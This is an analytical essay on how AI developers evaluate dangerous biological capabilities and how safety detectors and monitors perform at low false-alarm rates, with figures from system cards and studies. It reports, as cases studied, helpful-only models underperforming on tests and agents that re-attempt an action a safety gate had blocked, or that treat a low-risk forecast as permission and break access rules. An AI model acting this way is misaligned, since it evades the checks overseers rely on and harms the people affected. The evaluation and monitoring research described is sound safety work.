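A beach normally stays open until a sample or a nowcast gives the manager a reason to close it. Anthropic uses the opposite default for its AI models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release with ordinary safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, a model needs stronger safeguards if it reaches a threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below one.

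The default is reasonable because one error is much worse than the other. A developer who wrongly concludes that a model can't help someone build a weapon will release it to the public with weak protection. The opposite mistake leads the developer to block some harmless questions and spend money on security. The difference is large enough that, under the cost formula for warnings, the developer should add safeguards even when the model probably lacks the ability.

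In its system card for Claude Opus 4, a published document about the model and its tests, Anthropic divides its evaluations into two kinds. Rule-out evaluations are meant to show that a model is below a threshold. They use tasks that any model with the dangerous ability should manage, so failing them is evidence of safety, but passing them proves little. Rule-in evaluations are meant to show that a model has crossed a threshold. They require consistent success on harder tasks and usually involve an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do with the model than without it.

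Most of Anthropic's evaluations are rule-out tests, because uplift trials are slow and expensive. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) found that Anthropic was the only one of seven developers to have reported an uplift trial by July 2025.

### Claude Opus 4: under the limit but not ruled out

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. A model crossed the threshold for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, instead of the usual ASL-2, if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic measured that help against what people could do with the tools of 2023.

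The main biological tests gave these results:

| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial, planning a bioweapon | Acceptable risk up to 2.8× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Virology task 1, best of five attempts | Rule out below 50%, rule in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2, success within five attempts | Rule out below 50%, rule in above 80% | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
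| Bioweapons knowledge, questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Designing DNA that evades order screening | A full design for at least one pathogen | None | None |

No simple rule turns this table into a decision. Opus 4 was under the limit in the uplift trial and over the upper line on one virology task. Sonnet 4 was above the 50 percent rule-out line on both virology tasks, which put it in a middle zone that required more evaluation. Both models outscored the experts on the image questions, but so had Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model that Anthropic had released under ASL-2.

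The uplift trial came closest to measuring the threshold itself. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25 percent, the Sonnet 4 group 42 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent. Every participant made at least one critical error.

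Opus 4's uplift is 63 divided by 25, or about 2.5, which is below the limit of 2.8. But with groups this small, the ratio is very uncertain. If the internet group had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the same Opus 4 scores would have given an uplift of 2.9. Anthropic reports a margin of 13 points for both averages but doesn't define it. If that is the standard deviation among nine participants, a rough 95 percent interval for Opus 4's uplift runs from 1.8 to 3.6, which includes the limit. The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives 1.2 to 2.5, entirely below the limit.

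Anthropic's decisions match those intervals, although it doesn't report calculating them. It called Opus 4's result "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out ASL-3, but it ruled ASL-3 out for Sonnet 4. After questioning the models for three days, Deloitte's experts also saw substantially more risk from Opus 4 in parts of the bioweapons pathway, but no improvement in Sonnet 4 large enough to increase harm.

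The trial could support ruling the danger out, or fail to, but it could not show that a model had crossed Anthropic's upper threshold, the one for significant additional risk. That threshold was an uplift of 5× or a raw gain of 80 percentage points. The internet group scored 25 percent, so even a group that wrote perfect plans would have reached only 4× and gained 75 points.

So Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having determined that the model needed it, and reserved the right to remove the protections if later tests showed the model was below the threshold. The protections included classifiers that scan questions and answers for weapons-related material, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. They were ready in time because Anthropic had begun work on them before any model needed them, as its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes.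 A developer without finished safeguards would have had a much stronger incentive to treat 2.53 as a pass.

I think the decision was right, and the best part of the reasoning was treating 2.53 as an estimate with a margin of error. The weakness was that Anthropic had not published a rule for how close to 2.8 was too close. It could have announced beforehand that it would rule out ASL-3 only if the whole interval fell below 2.8. Readers could then have checked the decision, and a company in a greater hurry could not have decided that 2.53 was safely below it.

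### When one success matters

A model that solves 1 of 20 tasks scores 5 percent. That average is reassuring if the tasks are interchangeable, but alarming if the model solved the step where amateurs usually fail.

Repeated attempts make the average even less informative. If a model solves a task in 10 percent of attempts, the chance that it fails 20 independent attempts in a row is 0.9^20, or 12 percent. It therefore succeeds at least once 88 percent of the time. Evaluators call this quantity pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For a task with success probability *p*,

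pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Testers don't know *p*, so they run *n* attempts and count the successes, *c*. Putting *c*/*n* into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average, because the formula curves. The standard unbiased estimator, which OpenAI researchers published in 2021 for scoring computer code, is

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no success. With one success in ten attempts, exactly half of the groups of five include it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50 percent. The naive formula gives 41 percent.

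An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. If all ten attempts fail, the estimate is zero for every *k*. But ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26 percent, and a model with that rate would almost certainly succeed at least once in 20 attempts. Also, *k* can't exceed *n*, so ten attempts give no direct estimate for an attacker who makes a thousand.

Testers have to calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results, because an overall success rate doesn't show how the successes are spread across tasks. Anthropic ran Opus 4 ten times on a set of 42 hard software problems, and it solved an average of 16.6 per run. A model that solves the same 16 or 17 problems nearly every time could have that average, but so could a model with a 40 percent chance on every problem, which would solve almost all 42 at least once in ten runs. Both models would be below Anthropic's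 threshold, which was an average of 50 percent.

Anthropic chose a better threshold for another software test, in which Opus 4 had to write a program that finds near-duplicate lines in a file. An attempt succeeded if its F1 score was at least 80 percent. Opus 4's median score was 76.2 percent, so a typical attempt failed. But Anthropic had set its threshold for the test at success in 20 percent of attempts, and Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46, or 33 percent. Anthropic reports these counts, so readers can calculate a 95 percent interval of about 21 to 47 percent.

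Repeated attempts help an attacker only if the attacker can recognize the successful one. A hacker can run an exploit and see whether it works, so for the cybersecurity tests Anthropic reported whether the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts. For a set of questions about unusual biological engineering, it reported the mean score instead. Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but taking the best of 30 answers to each question raised its score to 0.81. Anthropic argued that the mean was more faithful because an adversary couldn't tell which answers were correct.

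The argument is sound, but it would also apply to the virology tasks, where Anthropic used the best of five. One defense of using the best of five is that a rule-out test should err toward overstating the ability. By that standard, the 0.81 deserved more weight too. Anthropic did print both numbers, so readers can disagree with its choice.

Averages can also exaggerate a danger. A model that completes each of ten necessary steps 90 percent of the time averages 90 percent, but if the steps are independent, it will complete all ten only 35 percent of the time. For a long weapons project, the score for the whole project is more informative than the average score for its steps.

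### Abilities a test fails to bring out

All these statistics describe a model given one prompt, one set of tools and one limit on time and computation. If those conditions hide an ability, a problem called under-elicitation, more attempts under the same conditions won't correct the estimate. Suppose weak prompting lowers a model's success rate on a task from 20 percent to 2 percent. A thousand attempts will then produce a 95 percent interval of roughly 1 to 3 percent, which is narrow but far below the 20 percent the model can achieve with better prompting.

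Anthropic's Opus 4 results contain a likely example. On a set of AI research tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.355 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.365, while the older Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.440. Anthropic was still investigating, but suggested that the gap arose partly because it had tuned the prompts mainly for Sonnet 3.7. All three scores were well below the rule-out line of 0.6. If the line had been 0.4, the test would have ruled out the danger for the newer models but not for the older one.

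Removing safeguards is meant to keep refusals from hiding an ability, but it can also lower a model's scores. On the first virology task, the finished versions of Anthropic's models scored higher than the "helpful-only" versions it had prepared for testing. More than a year later, when testing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still found that a helpful-only version occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks.

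The software that runs a test can also affect the scores. Anthropic updated its version of the virology image test in 2026. Under the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Under the new one, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59, so the order reversed. Anthropic considers these differences unimportant, and they were unimportant for its decision because all four scores are far above the expert average of 0.22. But if the threshold had been 0.57, Opus 5 would have crossed it only under the old version and Mythos 5 only under the new one.

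Budgets are harder to judge. For a task that involved designing RNA sequences, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Human participants had two to three hours. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the chemical and biological tests, estimates that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. But it prices a million tokens at $50 and a specialist's time at $150 to $250 an hour, which would make the ratio 6 to 15 times.

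Cost is a rough way to compare a person with a model, and nobody knows whether the two should get equal budgets. But the review is right to ask Anthropic to show how the score changes as the budget grows. If the score has levelled off, more computation is unlikely to reveal a hidden ability, but if it is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

Anthropic's results suggest that it was still rising. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure in a second version of the task, which gave it 24 hours of tool use, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts. The second version introduced the larger budget and the reports together, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects, but either way the first version did not show the best the model could do.

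### How system cards reported results in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1, which is much like the old ASL-3 threshold, covers significant help with known weapons for people with basic technical training. CB-2 covers novel weapons. A model crosses this second threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to get from a few world-leading specialists.

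Anthropic writes of CB-1 in the Mythos 5.1 card, "It is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold," but it treats the model as having crossed it. OpenAI takes the same approach in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), where it is "treating" three models as High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. High is the level at which its framework calls for extra safeguards. OpenAI (2026) did not hedge this way for GPT-6 Astra, which it called the first of its models to "reach the Critical level" of cybersecurity capability.

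The RNA design task is among the better-reported tests in the Mythos 5.1 card. Each model made eight attempts. The charts show individual runs as well as averages, but omit design runs that fell below the human median. The comparison group was 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology, tested since 2018. The sequences are unpublished, so the models can't have memorized the answers.

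Anthropic set two benchmarks for this task, a mean score above the 75th percentile of the humans and a mean score above the best human. One of Mythos 5.1's eight attempts beat the best human at predicting how sequences would behave, but a single attempt isn't enough to meet a benchmark based on the mean. The best attempt also matters, because a well-funded team of the kind CB-2 describes could try several designs and keep the best. Anthropic mentions that attempt and concludes that the model matches the top performers in that job market.

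Other results are harder to compare over time. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on the first virology task, slightly below the 0.83 of Opus 4, a much older model. Opus 4's score was the best of five attempts. The Mythos 5.1 card gives an "end-to-end score" without the number of attempts and refers readers to earlier cards for the method, so the apparent decline may only reflect a different statistic.

The threshold for the DNA screening test also changed. In 2025, a model reached it if it produced a full design that evaded several screening methods for at least one pathogen. In 2026, even the "low concern" level required a model to meet five criteria for all ten pathogens. Mythos 5.1 met them for one, which might have crossed the 2025 threshold but is far below the 2026 one. Anthropic has a reason to discount the result, since it doubts that the automatic grading identifies designs that would work.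 But a success on one pathogen does not count under a rule that requires all ten, and readers can see that there was one only because Anthropic published the number.

The decision on CB-2 rested mostly on human judgment. Experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median was 2. Of the three chemists, two considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4. The three chemists' ratings varied so widely that an average would be of little use.

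Anthropic also ran an exercise in which five PhD-level biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, planned a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two teams had a plant-disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

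That looks like substituting for scarce expertise, which is the ability CB-2 describes. Anthropic nevertheless placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment, misread papers and overconfident estimates that only an expert would catch. The outside review agrees that the model is probably below CB-2, but objects that the decision depends on the subjective views of perhaps fewer than ten experts.

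The next card gave more numbers but had the same problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that reproducing participants' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz supports the decision not to trigger CB-2, but asks "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". Without an answer, the 15-day estimate is evidence of a trend but can't show that the model is safe.

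### The costs of precaution

Treating every close result as a crossing can put all new models over the line, and then the line no longer helps anyone tell them apart. Anthropic had already declared the virology image test and the duplicate-finding task saturated in 2025. Mythos 5.1 then passed both virology tasks. The DNA screening test is the only automated CB-1 test it didn't pass, and Anthropic intends to retire it. Once that test is gone, no automated CB-1 test in the card will be able to show that a model as capable as Mythos 5.1 is below the threshold.

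Safeguards also get in the way of legitimate work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent in August to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. If every block it removed was a false alarm, at most about 15 percent of the original blocks were justified. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable is the version of Mythos with stronger safeguards, and that biomedical researchers who need fewer restrictions must apply for access.

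These costs don't justify waiting for proof of danger, but they are a reason not to use a single line with full restrictions on one side and ordinary access on the other. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding levels between them, based on how much a model reduces particular bottlenecks. Anthropic already does something similar without the labels. It placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 but still restricted access to the model's dual-use biology abilities. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefense newsletter, quotes the company as calling the CB-2 judgment "much less clear" than for any earlier model.

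Intermediate levels would be more useful if developers fixed the scores for them in advance, but the thresholds keep changing. *Section 2*, a summary of an earlier Claude system card, describes a February 2026 revision of Anthropic's policy that put less emphasis on binary thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and for the automation of AI research. Some revision is unavoidable when tests stop being useful so quickly. But a developer that changes its tests, its thresholds and its weighting of the evidence within a year should re-evaluate an older model under the new rules, so that readers can tell how much of any change in the results came from the model.

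### What the rules ask developers to disclose

Anthropic says its risk assessments must satisfy the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

The EU code, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. To address under-elicitation, signatories to its safety chapter agree to test models with methods that match what realistic attackers could do, and to leave a safety margin for abilities the tests may have missed. Before release, they send the EU's AI Office a report with their evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples can reveal a bad prompt or a broken tool that would not be apparent from a score alone.

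In the report, the developer must also explain why it considers the risks acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer be valid. This is close to what Mowshowitz asked for, but the full report goes to the regulator, and the public may see only a summary.

California's law requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part. For Mythos 5.1, outside experts joined the red-teaming, but the review found no sign that any third party had checked Anthropic's conclusion about chemical and biological risk. Anthropic had given outside groups a version of the model to assess other risks, such as autonomy.

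Full publication isn't a realistic alternative in this field, because detailed results could help someone build a weapon. For that reason, Anthropic withheld some thresholds and scores for Opus 4 but gave the complete assessment to its outside testing partners. An assessor can also examine the confidential evidence and publish only a verdict, as the biosecurity group SecureBio did for one of Anthropic's risk reports.

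## Detectors of harmful AI behavior at low false-alarm rates

Once a model is in use, developers also have to notice when someone misuses it or it misbehaves. A safety detector reads a prompt, an answer or an agent's planned action and scores how likely it is to be harmful. If the score reaches the decision threshold, the system can refuse, stop the agent or send the case to a human reviewer.

Some detectors are language models instructed to look for harm. Others are probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it processes a prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe requires far less additional computation than a second language model because the main model has already done most of the processing.

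Harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, so a detector's threshold usually depends on how many false alarms users and reviewers will tolerate. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of a safety filter for a local language setting, reports from field experience that false alarms can badly degrade user experience and raise maintenance costs. Many evaluations therefore fix the false-positive rate first, as Lucius and colleagues did for Chicago's pilot, and report sensitivity at that rate. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) does this at false-positive rates of 1, 5 and 10 percent.

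### Ten dangerous conversations in a million

Suppose 10 of a million conversations are dangerous, and a detector has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. It will flag 9 dangerous conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 warning in 100 will be real. At ten minutes per warning, a reviewer needs about 168 hours to read them all, roughly a month of full-time work. That may be a good use of a month. The detector is better than nothing if a miss is more than 111 times as bad as a false alarm. (This treats all dangerous conversations as equally bad, which severity-weighted measures avoid.)

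Raising sensitivity to 100 percent would catch one more dangerous conversation. Letting the false-positive rate rise to 1 percent would add 9,000 false alarms and nine months of work.

The odds that a warning is real follow a simple rule:

odds after a warning = odds before × (sensitivity / false-positive rate).

The ratio here is 900, which is excellent, but it multiplies starting odds of only 1 to 99,999. Many tools have much lower ratios. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests language models on a different task, spotting bad citations. At a base rate of 2 percent, about 24 of every 25 citations that GPT-5.1 flagged were false alarms, which implies a ratio of only about 2. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught a smaller share of the bad citations, but its precision was more than twice as high because it raised far fewer false alarms.

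A detector's false-positive rate also depends on which safe cases the testers use. Kramár and colleagues measured it separately on ordinary traffic and on "hard negatives", harmless prompts that are difficult to tell from attacks. Legitimate security work often resembles an attack, so a low rate on ordinary traffic doesn't show how often a security professional will be blocked.

Each detector's threshold was chosen to minimize a weighted sum of its error rates, with false alarms on ordinary traffic weighted most heavily. Weights on rates can be misleading when events are rare. With 10 dangerous conversations in a million, giving the false-alarm rate ten times the weight of the miss rate still makes one miss count as much as 10,000 false alarms.

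Using two detectors in sequence can reduce the compute needed. In one design, a probe that needs little compute classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. This combination used the language model less than 10 percent of the time and missed fewer attacks than the language model alone.

OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents raised a tolerable number of alerts. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, the monitor covered tens of millions of coding sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none at the highest level. That is at most about 1 alert per 10,000 sessions, and many came from OpenAI's deliberate tests. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure sensitivity, because nobody knows how many incidents employees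 missed.

### When reasoning hurts a detector

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) studied whether a detector works better if it reasons in writing before giving a verdict. In the safety detection task, a model judged whether a prompt or an answer was unsafe. In the hallucination detection task, it judged whether an answer was faithful to a given text. The models included ordinary Llama and Qwen language models, three models designed to reason, and three fine-tuned for one of the tasks.

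Each model's score was the probability it gave to the verdict "unsafe" or, for hallucinations, "fail". Chegini and colleagues measured accuracy at a threshold of 0.5. They then tightened the threshold until the false-positive rate was at most 1, 3 or 5 percent, and measured sensitivity.

A Llama model fine-tuned for safety detection was 80.6 percent accurate with reasoning and 76.9 percent accurate without it. But with reasoning, it wrongly flagged 15.3 percent of safe cases at the default threshold. When its false-positive rate was capped at 1 percent, the model caught 13.8 percent of unsafe cases with reasoning and 40.0 percent without it.

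Models without fine-tuning showed a similar pattern in safety detection. Each cell gives the average with reasoning, then without:

| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Sensitivity at 1% false positives | Sensitivity at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 65.8% / 54.5% | 0.733 / 0.801 | 3.5% / 21.7% | 20.9% / 41.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.7% / 80.0% | 0.852 / 0.882 | 29.5% / 31.8% | 55.1% / 57.4% |
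| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% / 78.6% | 0.855 / 0.876 | 21.7% / 33.5% | 52.8% / 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.9% / 79.4% | 0.886 / 0.885 | 30.4% / 32.6% | 59.7% / 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.8% / 80.5% | 0.882 / 0.879 | 24.1% / 36.1% | 57.8% / 62.5% |

Reasoning lowered sensitivity at both false-positive rates for all five models. Its effect on accuracy was less consistent than the paper's summary suggests, since Llama-3-8B became less accurate. Reasoning also raised sensitivity on some individual test sets. On CovidQA, a hallucination test, QwQ-32B caught 70.6 percent of the unfaithful answers with reasoning and 26.6 percent without, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

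Chegini and colleagues blame overconfidence. In one example, a model's estimate of the chance that a safe input was unsafe rose from 9 percent to 99 percent as it reasoned. Such extreme scores do harm when they move safe cases above unsafe ones near the top of the ranking, because the threshold then has to rise past those safe cases to keep false alarms rare. If every score became more extreme in the same way, the ranking would not change and the extreme scores wouldn't matter.

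Asking a model to state its confidence from 0 to 100 gave worse results than using its verdict probabilities. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, QwQ-32B's sensitivity with reasoning was 15.5 percent using stated confidence and 16.8 percent using verdict probabilities. Without reasoning, it was 10.0 percent and 30.6 percent. Stated confidence comes in coarse steps, which limits the choice of thresholds. If a model gives its top score to 3 percent of safe cases, no threshold can catch any harmful cases while keeping false positives to 1 percent.

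Chegini and colleagues suggest averaging the scores with and without reasoning. Averaging worked well for QwQ-32B on hallucinations, but on the safety tests it gave Qwen2.5-32B a sensitivity of 33.0 percent, compared with 36.1 percent without reasoning.

These models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current detectors. A false-positive rate of 1 percent is also too high for many uses. If 10 of a million conversations were dangerous, Qwen2.5-32B without reasoning would catch three or four of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

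### Two detectors with the same AUC

Qwen2.5-32B had nearly the same AUC with and without reasoning, with a tiny advantage for reasoning. At a false-positive rate of 15 percent, both versions caught 78.1 percent of unsafe cases. At 1 percent, the version without reasoning caught 50 percent more unsafe cases than the version with it.

Two hypothetical detectors, C and D, both have an AUC of exactly 0.80 but have different curves of sensitivity against false-positive rate. Detector C scores 60 percent of dangerous cases higher than any safe case, but can't distinguish the other 40 percent from safe cases. Its curve rises vertically to 60 percent sensitivity, then climbs in a straight line to the top right corner. Detector D ranks every dangerous case among the riskiest-looking 40 percent of safe cases, but can't distinguish dangerous cases from safe ones within that group. Its curve climbs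 steadily from zero to 100 percent sensitivity at a false-positive rate of 40 percent, and stays there.

| False-positive rate | Sensitivity of C | Sensitivity of D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60.0% | 0.25% |
| 1% | 60.4% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 64.0% | 25.0% |
| 40% | 76.0% | 100% |

If 10 in a million conversations are dangerous, detector C catches 6 of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, while detector D will probably catch none. AUC barely reflects this difference because performance below that rate can contribute at most 0.001 to it.

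AUC also cannot show that a threshold is out of date. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying language model without changing the probes or their thresholds. In the worst of 18 tests, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any test. An update can raise nearly all scores together, which preserves the ranking but pushes many harmless prompts over the threshold. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false-positive rate back to its target without new labels. Developers should measure a detector's false-positive rate again after every model update.

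### Guardrails that look ahead

Some detectors are designed to predict harm before an AI agent acts. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested guardrails in which a language model forecasts the consequences of the agent's next action. Four models worked as agents on digital office tasks, such as filing a compliance report, and on simulated household tasks. They worked without forecasts, with forecasts they could request but did not have to follow, or with a gate that blocked actions when the forecast risk was too high.

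The table compares working without forecasts to working with the gate. The office scores run from 0 to 100, and the safety score falls when agents break rules about tools, files and information.

| Agent's model | Office safety score | Office task completion | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
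| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The gate raised the office safety score for all four models but increased safe completion of household tasks for only one. It also used about six times as many tokens on office tasks and three times as many on household tasks.

Optional forecasts helped less. In the office tasks, they lowered the safety score for two models and raised it for two. Agents usually changed their next action after seeing a forecast, but the change replaced an unsafe action with a safe one in at most 20 percent of the recorded cases. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra never requested a forecast, but its safe completion rate was still 5.5 points lower when forecasts were available, so some of the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

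Zhao and colleagues also scored seven forecasting models on recorded tasks, up to six actions ahead. Some models were fairly accurate but missed many risky actions. Several caught a much smaller share when forecasting beyond the current action. For Qwen3.5-27B, forecasting six actions ahead step by step was more accurate than forecasting the result directly, but caught a smaller share of the risky actions. The study charts these rates without giving counts of misses and false alarms, so readers can't tell how many risky actions each rate is based on.

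Better forecasts alone might not have solved the problem, because an accurate check of one action doesn't prevent a violation several actions later. In one test, the researchers replaced the forecast with the actual result of running the action in a separate copy of the environment. Qwen3.5-27B scored 84.7 for safety, about the same as the 85.1 it scored with ordinary forecasts.

Some agents also treated a low-risk forecast as permission. In one office task, an agent prepared a report and filed it after receiving a risk score of zero, and the evaluator recorded a violation of an access rule. In a household task, the gate first stopped an agent from pouring water near a live power strip. The agent tried and failed to switch the strip off, then proposed pouring again. The forecast risk was now 0.45, below the gate's threshold of 0.7, so the gate let the action through and the safety check failed.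 If the scores are calibrated, a threshold of 0.7 makes sense only if blocking a safe action is more than twice as bad as allowing an unsafe one.

Reversing the forecasts made the gate tend to block safe actions and allow risky ones, yet Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose to 90.1, while its task completion fell to 13.7. Gemini-3.7-Flash scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. Agents that do almost nothing break few rules, just as a beach that is always closed has no sick swimmers. A guardrail's safety score is therefore hard to interpret without the task completion score.

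### What happens to each score as events become rarer

The next table shows how the detector from the million-conversation example performs as dangerous conversations become rarer. Its sensitivity stays at 90 percent and its false-positive rate at 0.1 percent. The precision-recall area is the area under a curve of precision against sensitivity, calculated here assuming that scores for safe and dangerous cases follow bell curves of equal width.

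| Base rate | Accuracy | Accuracy of never warning | Precision | F1 | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.80% | 99.00% | 90.1% | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.89% | 99.90% | 47.4% | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.90% | 99.99% | 8.3% | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.90% | 99.999% | 0.9% | 0.02 | 0.48 |

Accuracy rises slightly, even though the detector becomes less accurate than one that never warns. F1 falls from 0.90 to 0.02 because precision drops sharply. The fall in F1 reflects a real burden on reviewers, but it also means that F1 scores from test sets with different base rates aren't comparable.

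Three other measures are the same in every row: the AUC (0.999 under the bell-curve assumption), the sensitivity at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, and the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity (0.948). *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) notes that AUC is calculated from sensitivity and specificity, so, like them, it doesn't depend on the base rate.

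Researchers often recommend the precision-recall area over AUC for rare events. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show that rarity isn't a good reason to prefer it. If we set the threshold at the score of each dangerous case in turn and average the results,

AUC = 1 − average of (false-positive rate),

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − base rate) × average of (false-positive rate / share of all cases flagged).

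The precision-recall area weights false alarms by dividing by the share of cases flagged, so they count for much more at strict thresholds, where the detector flags few cases. The metric therefore rewards a good ranking near the top of the list. McDermott and colleagues say this is appropriate when false alarms are worse than misses, however common the events are. The precision-recall area would easily separate detectors C and D, since at a base rate of 1 in 100,000 it is about 0.60 for C and close to zero for D.

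The precision-recall area still averages over many thresholds, and it can favor groups in which the event is more common. If a detector covers both fraud and weapons, and fraud is much more common, choosing between versions of the detector by this score could favor improvements on fraud. Sofaer, Hoeting and Jarnevich (2019), in *The area under the precision‐recall curve as a performance metric*, recommend it as a complement to other metrics when modeling where species live, but conclude that no single metric allows comparison across datasets.

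Sensitivity at a fixed false-positive rate is the most direct measure for someone who can review only a limited number of flagged cases, but it needs a lot of data. With 1,000 safe test cases, a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent allows only one false alarm, so a single unusual case can determine the threshold.

### Does rarity push the threshold to an extreme?

Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, objects to F1 and the Matthews correlation because the threshold that maximizes either score moves toward 1 as events become rarer, until the detector hardly ever warns. In simulations with base rates from 1 in 100 down to 1 in a million, the best threshold for F1 ranged from 0.55 to 0.99 for a moderately good detector. The range for the Matthews correlation was almost the same.

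A detector with three possible settings shows the effect:

| Setting | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | F1 at 1 in 10 | F1 at 1 in 100 | F1 at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 1% | **0.90** | 0.62 | 0.002 |
| Medium | 70% | 0.1% | 0.82 | **0.78** | 0.014 |
| Strict | 30% | 0.001% | 0.46 | 0.46 | **0.26** |

The detector is the same throughout, but F1 favors a stricter setting each time the base rate falls. Nikolopoulos proposes a "rare-event-stable" score instead:

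sensitivity / [*α* × false-positive rate + (1 − *α*)],

where a higher *α* gives false alarms more weight. The base rate doesn't appear in the formula, so the preferred setting never changes. With *α* at 0.5 the score always favors the loose setting, and with *α* at 0.99 it always favors the medium one.

The setting shouldn't necessarily stay the same, though. Suppose a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. At a base rate of 1 in 100, moving from medium to loose adds about 4.5 false alarms per extra catch, which is clearly worthwhile. At 1 in 100,000, the same move adds about 4,500 per extra catch, which is too many. Moving from strict to medium adds only about 250, so medium is now the best setting. If the relative harm of misses and false alarms stays fixed, the threshold should rise as events become rarer, but choosing it by F1 raises it too far in this example.

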